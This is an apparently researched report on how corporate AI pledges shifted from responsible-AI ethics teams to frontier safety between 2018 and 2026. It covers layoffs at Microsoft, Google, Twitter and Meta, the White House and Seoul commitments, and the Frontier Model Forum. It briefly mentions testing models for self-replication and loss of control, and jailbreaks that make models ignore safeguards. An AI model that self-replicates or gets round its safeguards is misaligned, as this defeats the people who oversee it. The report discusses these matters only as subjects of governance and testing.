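# How corporate AI commitments moved from responsible AI to frontier safety in 2023

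## Responsible AI before 2023 and the cuts to ethics teams

Responsible AI is the practice by which large technology companies govern their own AI systems. They publish principles, review risky projects and employ specialists, mostly to keep products fair, private, transparent and accountable. The practice took shape in the second half of the 2010s, and until 2022 it was most of what a company like Microsoft or Meta could cite as oversight of its AI. In 2023 the best-known corporate promises turned to frontier safety, which aims to prevent severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Those promises were voluntary commitments, public pledges with no legal penalty for breaking them. Around the same time, several companies closed or scattered their responsible AI teams, and people have argued since about whether the two changes were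 connected.

### Principles, review offices and ethics teams

In 2018 Microsoft adopted six AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), Brad Smith, the company's president, called accountability the bedrock of the other five. He used the word to mean that people must be able to oversee the machines, and that whoever designs or runs a machine must answer for it.

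Principles this broad do not specify what an engineer should build, so Microsoft relied on other bodies to develop more specific rules. Smith and the researcher Eric Horvitz had already founded an advisory committee in 2016, according to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website. Its members came from technology, ethics, law and policy, and they recommended rules. In 2019 the company added an Office of Responsible AI and a first Responsible AI Standard, the internal document that turns the principles into requirements for product teams. A second version followed in 2022, according to the timeline in Microsoft's *Emerging AI Trends and Responsible AI Shared* (2023). From 2019 Microsoft also reviewed "sensitive uses" case by case, and it had completed roughly 600 reviews by May 2023. Under the current criteria, set out in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a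 use is sensitive if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Software that decides which patients get care first would qualify.

An ethics team worked closer to the product than an office that writes company-wide rules. It studied what harm a particular feature might do and helped the feature's designers reduce it, which such an office can rarely do in detail.

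Frontier safety covers different harms from a sensitive-use review, and its scope depends on what a model can do rather than what a system is for. A sensitive-use review can cover a system with quite a simple model inside, while frontier safety applies only to frontier models. These are general-purpose models at or beyond the most capable level of their time, though companies and governments draw that line in different places. Microsoft's policy for such models, first published in February 2025, covers capabilities that someone could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. An update in early 2026 clarified how the company tracks loss of control.

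Responsible AI and frontier safety work can overlap. Meta (2023), in a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, described its red-teaming of Llama 2, in which testers deliberately tried to make the model fail or do harm. They tried to elicit sexually explicit content, bad medical advice and privacy violations. Meta also tested whether the model could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called the findings marginal.

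### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team was largest in 2020, when it had roughly 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Most of what is publicly known about its end comes from Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a March 2023 article that draws on current and former employees and a recording of an internal meeting. The recording is the article's best evidence because in it an executive gives his reasons to his own staff rather than to the press.

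Former members described their job as translating the principles from the Office of Responsible AI for product designers. One said designers would read the principles and have no idea how they applied, so the team would show them, or write rules where none existed. One of the team's tools was Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause and discussed them while they could still change it. The team published the game as part of a larger toolkit.

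By 2022 the team was mainly concerned with OpenAI's models, which Microsoft was adding to one product after another. That year it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from text using OpenAI's DALL-E. In testing, prompts with little more than an artist's name and a medium such as "painting" produced images that the researchers found almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. They expected artists to complain and warned of damage to Microsoft's brand. They also questioned OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made. If a generator reproduces someone's work, they argued, it is ethically suspect to tell the user that they own the result. Their proposals included blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would sell an artist's work to people who searched for the artist's name. Employees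 told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, but it did not claim to have adopted either proposal, so the two accounts are compatible.

That same October a reorganisation reduced the team to about seven. In the recorded meeting, John Montgomery, corporate vice-president of AI, explained that Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's latest models and their successors to customers fast. An employee asked him to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about the company's negative effects on society and that those effects were significant. Montgomery refused, saying the pressures would stay the same, but said the team would survive: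 "It's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving". The central hub would hand over more of its work and responsibilities to the individual product groups. Microsoft transferred most of the members elsewhere in the company, and those who stayed found it hard to carry out the team's plans with so few people.

About five months later, on 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. Some newspapers date the cut to January, probably because it was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs that Microsoft had begun that month.

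Microsoft did not dispute that the team was gone, but said that the Office of Responsible AI remained and that its overall investment in the work was growing, with more people in product teams and in the Office than six years earlier. A spokesperson told Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, that "hundreds" of staff worked on AI ethics across the company. Later figures support this. Smith counted nearly 350 people in May 2023, and the total reached 400 by the end of that year, according to The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024). However, only somewhat more than half of the 400 did the work full-time, and the increase included existing employees as well as new hires.

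Microsoft had more people working on responsible AI after the closure than before it, but it had lost the group that worked directly with designers to ask what could go wrong. The headcount doesn't show whether the product groups took over that work. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that the company had spread ethical principles throughout its organisation, but that this arrangement was probably not stable in the long run without the extra central team.

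Microsoft's formal processes, at least, have lasted. By June 2026 the company had received more than 1,900 submissions for sensitive-use review since 2019, over 450 of them in the preceding twelve months. It also had "responsible AI champions" in its product groups to help with daily implementation. A council of senior executives, headed by Smith and Kevin Scott, oversees the programme. Scott was one of the two men whose hurry Montgomery had given as his reason in 2022.

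### Google, Twitter and Meta

Other companies' cases are often listed with Microsoft's, though they differ a good deal. The earliest involved a single researcher and a dispute over a paper. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had written a critical study of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, with colleagues. In November 2020 her superiors told her to retract it. She objected and set conditions for staying. She also wrote to an internal mailing list, and Platformer published the email in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. By her account, more than 30 researchers had received the paper for comment and the publicity and policy staff had known about it for two months, yet the criticism reached her only through a confidential document that a manager could read aloud to her.

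Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, gave staff a different account. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, though the rules required two weeks, and that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He treated Gebru's conditions as an offer to resign, which Google had accepted. Gebru says that Google fired her, and Fortune (2020) reported both accounts. Dean later apologised for how the company had handled her exit and announced new policies, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, an item in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter. Google kept an ethics group, but the episode had shown that managers could decide what its researchers were allowed to publish about the company's technology.

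In November 2022, Elon Musk laid off Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's group for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability, and all but one member of the 18-person team. Gizmodo placed the cut on the evening the mass layoffs began, while Bove put it some days earlier. The group had offered prizes to outsiders who found bias in Twitter's systems and had helped to correct an image-cropping algorithm that seemed to favour white faces. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, written before Musk bought the company, praised this research but added that any executive could easily make a case against paying for it. Twitter lost well over half of its workforce in the takeover, so the closure is weak evidence of a judgment about AI ethics in particular. There is still some evidence of such a judgment, because team members knew that Musk meant to eliminate the group and rushed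 out months of research before he arrived.

Meta had two separate teams that people often confuse. One of these, Responsible Innovation, consisted of about 20 engineers and ethicists who assessed civil rights and ethics on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it in September 2022. Taylor (2022) pointed out in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* that one of the company's vice-presidents had praised the team a year earlier. Meta told Bove that most of the team's members moved to product teams within the company.

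The other team, Responsible AI, worked on bias in the company's models. In 2022 Meta took it out of the central AI division and had it report to a department called Social Impact, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter. In its summit statement of October 2023, Meta wrote that it continued "to invest in our Responsible AI Team", but about a month later it split the team up. It reassigned most of the staff to the generative AI group and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*, which summarised an internal post seen by The Information. A spokesman said that most of the former team would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta, and that the change would let the company "better scale to meet our future needs". The split came four months after Meta joined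 the White House commitments, which included a pledge to empower trust and safety teams.

In October 2025 Meta let go of more than 100 people in its risk organisation and automated most of the risk assessments that staff had done by hand, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer, told employees that automated reviews were more consistent and more accurate.

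### How many people, and why the teams were weak

The cuts to ethics teams affected few people. A March 2023 Financial Times report, reposted in Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*, put the number "in the dozens" across Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter, while the industry was cutting tens of thousands of jobs. The individual cases fit that estimate: fewer than 10 jobs at Microsoft, 17 at Twitter and a handful at Twitch, Amazon's streaming service. Google would not say how many ethics staff were among the more than 12,000 layoffs at its parent company, and it told Bove that the newspaper's claims were inaccurate.

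The newspaper did not say how many such staff the five companies originally employed, so the share who left cannot be calculated from its figure. The companies' own figures are hard to add up because Microsoft's total includes people who do the work part-time, and Snap, the social media firm, says it has no dedicated ethics team but employs people to develop products responsibly.

Teams like Twitch's tended to begin in response to complaints. Women and people of colour had long complained of harassment on the platform, and critics said its recommendation algorithms made matters worse, according to a Washington Post account retold in *Tech Firms are Laying Off Their AI Ethicists (Sigh)* (Nelson, 2023). Twitch set up a team to examine the algorithms. In March 2023 it laid off the team, among about 400 job cuts, and made every group that worked on AI products responsible for bias. A former member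 said that colleagues who had handled the subject alongside other duties had moved to different topics, according to the full Post article, which Prasashan reposted. If that is right, Twitch gave these groups responsibility for bias just as the people who knew most about it stopped working on it.

Facebook and its rivals had likewise invested in research on the social effects of their products after the scandal over foreign propaganda in the 2016 American election. A team that a company creates to answer criticism is vulnerable to cuts once the criticism fades or money gets tight. Chowdhury told the Post that companies see AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center". Platformer added that these teams are also vulnerable because their job is to say "no" or "slow down" to colleagues who want to ship, and to write down risks that may later turn up in a lawsuit. Gebru had come to regard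 the effort as "window dressing". The former Twitch employee thought that ethics researchers must show their employers how listening to them makes money in the long run. Microsoft's team had tried a similar argument when it wrote about brand damage, but its members said it still did not get the two measures it had asked for.

Most of this evidence is testimony from people who had lost their jobs or left in anger, so it is better evidence of how the work felt from inside than of how often such teams changed a product. Not all of them wanted a strong central team. Chowdhury saw possible advantages in placing ethics staff closer to product development, if companies were serious about it. Josh Simons, a former Facebook AI ethics researcher, called the teams one of the few internal bastions for people affected by AI systems, and in the same interview objected to engineers deciding how society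 is shaped.

The argument for spreading ethics work across teams is still in use. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reported that OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, Chloé Bakalar, left in 2026 and that the company did not replace her. OpenAI said that ethics has no single owner there and that several research teams build it into the models. Bakalar had also said publicly that ethics is everyone's responsibility, but she said so while it was her job to lead the work.

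Companies rarely mentioned frontier safety when explaining the cuts of 2022 and 2023. Montgomery cited speed, Twitch the economy, and Meta scaling. None said it was moving money from bias to catastrophic risk, which counts against the view that the newer concern pushed out the older one at this stage. But the two were already competing for attention. In the last week of March 2023, as newspapers were reporting the layoffs, Musk and a large group of researchers and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Chowdhury, whom Musk had laid off five months before, responded that talk of AI coming alive distracts from problems companies already have, such as how to stop a bank's chatbot from using racial slurs.

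## The White House commitments of July 2023 and how far companies kept them

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice-President Harris called the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to discuss the risks of AI. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence features, bringing the total to sixteen.

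The White House still used the older vocabulary. Its fact sheet for the July announcement, kept in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the pledges a critical step "toward developing responsible AI". It also described bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy as dangers that AI had already shown to be common. The commitments covered both these dangers and much newer ones.

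### The eight commitments

The White House's official text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, groups the commitments under safety, security and trust. The two on safety come closest to frontier safety. In the first, companies promised to have their own staff and independent experts red-team new models, with particular attention to five subjects. Four concern what a model can do: whether it makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, whether it helps people find and exploit flaws in software, what it can do when connected to tools and physical systems, and whether it can copy itself. The fifth is societal risk, "such as bias and discrimination".

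In the second commitment, companies promised to share information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities, trust and safety risks, and attempts to get around safeguards. They had to set up or join a forum for this, and four of the seven founded the Frontier Model Forum five days later.

The third and fourth commitments are about security. Companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that would let anyone who had them run the model. They would limit access to staff who needed the weights for their work and run programmes to detect insiders who might steal them. Companies also promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through new bounties and prizes or by extending their existing bug bounty programmes to AI. Twitter's ethics group had previously rewarded outsiders for finding bias.

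Most of the older concerns are in the four commitments on trust. The fifth commitment is to develop watermarks or similar marks so that people can recognise AI-generated sound and images. The sixth is to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and effects on fairness and bias. The seventh resembles the work of a responsible AI office. It covers research on societal risks, including how to avoid discrimination and protect privacy, along with child protection and "empowering trust and safety teams". The eighth is a promise to do good by supporting work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and by helping students, workers and citizens understand AI and benefit from it.

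The text therefore combines responsible AI with frontier safety, which suggests that companies didn't simply drop responsible AI from their promises in 2023. The first, sixth and seventh commitments all mention bias. But the emphasis had shifted toward dangerous capabilities. The part on those capabilities tells testers what to look for, while the part on bias research doesn't specify what a company must study or how much. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, observed that the text emphasised national security. The risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, by contrast, often places such concerns alongside privacy and fairness. The commitments also contain nothing like Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews of particular applications.

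The promise to empower trust and safety teams came four months after Microsoft closed its ethics and society team. Brandie Nonnecke, the founding director of a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew (2023) that recent cuts to trust and safety teams were one reason for scepticism. She also objected that the companies wanted to help write the criteria by which others would judge them.

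### Which models the text covers, and what it leaves out

A scope clause above the list narrows many of these promises. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The July text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These models were already on the market, and all of them fell outside the clause. OpenAI could therefore build another product on GPT-4 without having to red-team the model or report on its bias. Those commitments would apply only when it released a more powerful model.

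The clause limits the promises on red-teaming, weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports, which all refer to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope". The promise to research societal risks has no such wording. Companies therefore promised to study bias generally, but to test for it and report on it only in their most powerful new generative models. Many of the systems that responsible AI teams had worried about were neither new nor especially powerful. Twitter's image-cropping algorithm and a bank's loan-scoring software would both have been out of scope, however unfair their results were.

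The White House changed the test for which models are covered when it wrote the commitments for the second group of signatories. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers any model more powerful than the best one the same company has produced. A company whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could have signed the July version and then released several improved models without any of them being covered, whereas the September version covers each improvement on the company's own best model. The September text is looser in one respect, because it asks testers to consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

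In its fact sheet on the commitments, the White House said the companies would test their "AI systems" before release, but did not mention the scope clause. It also said users would know when content is AI-generated, although the commitment covers only audio and images. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that this did not address text-based disinformation. They could not tell whether text was excluded because it is technically difficult to watermark.

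The two omissions they thought most notable concern the decision to release a model. One is open release, in which a company publishes the weights for anyone to download and modify. Meta had done this with some of its most advanced models, while most other signatories were more reluctant, sometimes citing the danger of misuse. The commitments protect weights that a company wants to keep secret but contain no rule for deciding when publishing them would be too dangerous. The companies probably disagreed too much to adopt a common rule.

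The commitments also omit any link between test results and deployment. A company must red-team a model, but the text does not require senior managers to see the results before they approve a launch, or outside experts to test the final version rather than an earlier one. It also sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. The introduction states a general duty to make products safe before release, but a company could still find that its model gave real help to someone building a weapon, publish the finding, release the model anyway, and argue that it had kept all eight commitments.

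No one was responsible for settling such an argument. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

### Early checks on compliance

Journalists made the first attempts to check whether companies had kept their commitments. In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the review's findings. Companies had made progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but there was less evidence on information sharing, public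 reporting and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. The review relied on short answers from the companies, so it shows what they wanted credit for more reliably than what they did.

Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan, told the magazine that she saw some good practices in how companies treated their own products. But she said they were nowhere near where they should be on governance and "protection of rights at large", according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Her complaint, from the responsible AI side, was that companies had improved their models faster than their treatment of the people AI affects.

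Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published around the same anniversary, found gaps on the frontier side too. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could self-replicate, which the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which might be a precursor. Stein-Perlman also found that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He still thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, because the wording was so loose that even a bounty with large exclusions arguably complied.

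### The scoring study

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments. For the seventh commitment, for example, they asked whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two of the researchers searched documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024 and independently scored each company one or zero on every indicator. They ignored press reports and leaks, so stories about layoffs could not lower a score.

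The two scorers rated 16 companies on 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The whole group settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but with only two possible answers, people who guessed would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague, so it also shows how hard it is to establish whether a company has kept them.

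OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%). It got full marks for red-teaming (three points), information sharing (four), outside reporting of flaws (two) and watermarking (four). It got two of three points for securing model weights, five of seven for public reporting, three of four for societal risks and two of three for society's greatest challenges. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Members of the Frontier Model Forum generally scored higher than other signatories, partly because membership itself earned points.

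The mean was 53.3% in the body of the version published in October 2025 in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society. Abstracts of different versions give 52%, 53% and 54%. The averages for each commitment, from the same study's score table, vary much more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |
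| 4. Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Watermarking of audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The watermarking score is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

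The score for rewarding outside reports is probably too low. The White House text let companies choose between starting a new bounty and adding AI to an existing one, but the study gave a separate point for each. Adobe extended its existing programme to its image generator and so received only half marks. Eight of the sixteen companies did at least one of the two, so on a plain reading half kept this commitment.

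Model-weight security has the lowest average score by either of the paper's figures, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which is among the eleven companies with a zero in the text but has full marks in the score table. Either way, most signatories published nothing that showed how they protect their weights. They may have had good reasons, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief, and some signatories largely do not develop their own models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so a company can evidently disclose something without revealing every detail.

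Companies scored higher on the older concerns than on the newer ones, averaging 55% on societal risks and 64% on public reporting, against 35% on red-teaming. These scores do not show that companies took bias more seriously than weapons. The seventh commitment, on societal risks, has bias in its title, but none of its four indicators covers research on bias. Adobe had published research on fairness, but the scorers gave it no credit because they did not count fairness as AI safety research. A company could get full marks on this commitment, as Google did, without being assessed on whether it researched discrimination.

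The indicator on reporting societal risks comes closer to measuring whether companies tested for unequal treatment. Seven companies earned the point, but Meta and Microsoft did not. However, Amazon earned it for describing tests on hate speech, political misinformation and extremism, so a point doesn't guarantee that a company had measured unequal treatment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied the scorers that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list. Amazon described testing for fairness and safety but failed on the newer items, because the scorers found no sign that it tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use.

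Only two of the sixteen signatories, Google and Inflection, showed publicly that they empower their trust and safety teams. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. Google and Inflection had made trust and safety assessments part of the process before a model's launch, and had authorised their teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team created four years earlier, but the scorers found no clear evidence that the company empowered its trust and safety staff. Even OpenAI did not earn the point. Trust and safety teams deal largely with abuse by users, so their work only partly overlaps with what Microsoft's ethics and society team did. This is still the most relevant result for the dispute about ethics teams, because the text contained no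 other promise about the standing of such staff inside a company.

A zero means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove a breach. Only the sixth commitment obliges companies to publish what they have done. Some zeros are hard to take literally, such as the one Anthropic got for advancing privacy because the scorers found nothing relevant. The scorers also gave a one for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

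The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, while those that joined in September averaged 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the text better. They recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge whether a company would have done the same without signing.

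### Their standing since 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. The order had expanded on the commitments, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies' self-regulation*, but the commitments did not depend on it, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them. The companies said in 2023 that they intended the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text has no expiry date and does not specify who decides when that condition has been met or whether a state law would be enough.

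In practice, the commitments' standing depends on whether each company still acknowledges them. In early 2025 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) described this as a retreat on bias, but added that co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments. On a page about its pledges, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic links its risk assessments and public reports to later agreements, such as the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct. The page also mentions research on discriminatory outputs, so the company has not dropped its work on bias. In a reply published by the Brennan Center (2025), Amazon wrote that it continued to invest in line with the commitments,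 and cited red-teaming, industry partnerships and its work on marking AI-generated content.

In September 2026 Trump obtained new voluntary promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). All of these except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original seven signatories, did not sign the accord. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord centres on internal controls and independent audits. It therefore addresses the question of outside checks, which the 2023 commitments left open.

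## The Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments, 2023 to 2026

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most capable models. Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, companies from several countries agreed to publish rules for handling severe risks. The Forum and the Seoul commitments both continued the frontier safety parts of the White House commitments but very little of the responsible AI parts.

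### The Forum's remit

The Forum was never a general responsible AI body, even at its broadest. In their launch announcement (Anthropic, 2023), the founders promised to identify practices that would reduce "a wide range of potential risks", but they did not list the risks. The announcement does not mention weapons, bias or privacy. Most of its research topics were technical, and they included making models withstand inputs designed to fool them, working out what happens inside a model, and supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.

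The Frontier Model Forum has since become more specific about its main concern, which it now describes as significant risks to public safety and security, including advanced cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Its four workstreams cover biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems, and the frameworks that companies use to manage severe risks.

The Forum's founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition would exclude a model soon after its release, because the model would then be one of the existing ones. Under the current definition, a general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can trail the leader by some months and still join. Members must also have a record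 of safety work and intend to contribute.

Amazon and Meta have joined the four founders, and all six companies have a seat on the board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. Microsoft's representative is Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, while OpenAI's is its head of national security policy. At Microsoft, at least, the responsible AI office has taken part in frontier safety work.

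The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, all from companies that were spending far more on building AI. It also supports the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million program to fund outside research that the founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025.

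One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. Evaluators use it to estimate whether a model could help someone overcome obstacles that written instructions leave out. Another grant supported about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models assist with bacterial weapons. The second round also covered synthetic content and AI agents, which took the fund slightly beyond weapons and hacking.

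In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing sensitive information, some 20 months after the founders had promised the White House they would share it. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. About a year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. It gave no count of these exchanges and no example of a danger they had averted, so outsiders can't judge how useful the exchanges were. The Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies next.

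The Forum's 2026 work includes a system for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that capability is, and how easily someone could discover and use the jailbreak. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* opens the first version to public comment until 21 December 2026. Two years earlier, several members' bug bounties had excluded jailbreaks. A shared scale makes it harder to treat all jailbreaks as equally trivial, though it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for reports.

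Critics suspected from the first day that the Forum would also serve its members' political interests. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the Forum as possibly the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told him that any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. Fagan thought lawmakers would still need the companies' expertise and were themselves responsible for resisting undue influence.

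The Forum, whose member companies fund it and fill its board, says it does not lobby. That could be true in the ordinary sense of pressing for or against particular bills, but the Forum could still affect the law by developing methods that legislators later adopt.

### The Seoul text, clause by clause

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments, including all seven original signatories. The other seven were xAI, Mistral, Samsung, Naver, Zhipu, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, so the agreement included companies from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates.

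The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight commitments. The first commits companies to assessing a frontier model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider both the model's capabilities and the setting in which people will use it.

Under the second commitment, a company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions, give examples, and monitor how close its models are to those thresholds. The text does not define "severe". A separate agreement at the same summit shows the governments' priorities more clearly. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks such as help in building biological and chemical weapons.

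Companies must then explain how they will keep risks below their thresholds, including by protecting unreleased weights, and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the fourth commitment, the strongest in the document, companies promise that "in the extreme" they will not develop or deploy a model at all if precautions cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The White House text did not make release depend on what testers found. But under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Governments and other trusted outsiders advise but have no veto.

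The remaining four commitments support this system. Companies promise to keep improving their methods, to assign staff and "sufficient resources", and to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, which apparently allows a company to comply by saying that none do.

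The companies were to publish all of this in a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A frontier safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, how it tests for them and what it does if it finds them.

### What happened to bias and privacy

Before the numbered commitments, the Seoul text has a list of current best practices that companies agreed to follow. The list has the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, in the same order, which makes the changes easy to see:

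| White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Red-team for weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication and societal risks such as bias | Red-team for "severe and novel threats" |
| Share information with companies and governments | "Work toward" sharing information |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Kept |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Kept, as a promise of incentives |
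| Mark AI-generated audio and images | Kept |
| Report capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and effects on fairness and bias | Kept, without fairness and bias |
| Research societal risks, including discrimination and privacy; protect children; empower trust and safety teams | Research the societal risks of frontier models |
| Help with society's greatest challenges and help people understand AI | Help with the world's greatest challenges |

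The Seoul text does not contain the words "bias", "discrimination" or "privacy". A company can still count research on bias as work on societal risks, but it no longer has to. The scope of that research also shrank. The White House promise to study societal risks covered AI in general, whereas every mention of a model or system in the Seoul text refers only to frontier AI. Companies that signed both texts still had their earlier promises, but the seven new companies had none.

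The Seoul text is broader in one respect, because it applies to general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. It therefore still applies when a company releases a model that only equals its rivals' best.

### How a threshold triggers a safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how these policies work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the second version at length. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

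OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. For each, it works out how a model could lead to severe harm, and an internal advisory group reviews that analysis. The company then sets two thresholds, High and Critical.

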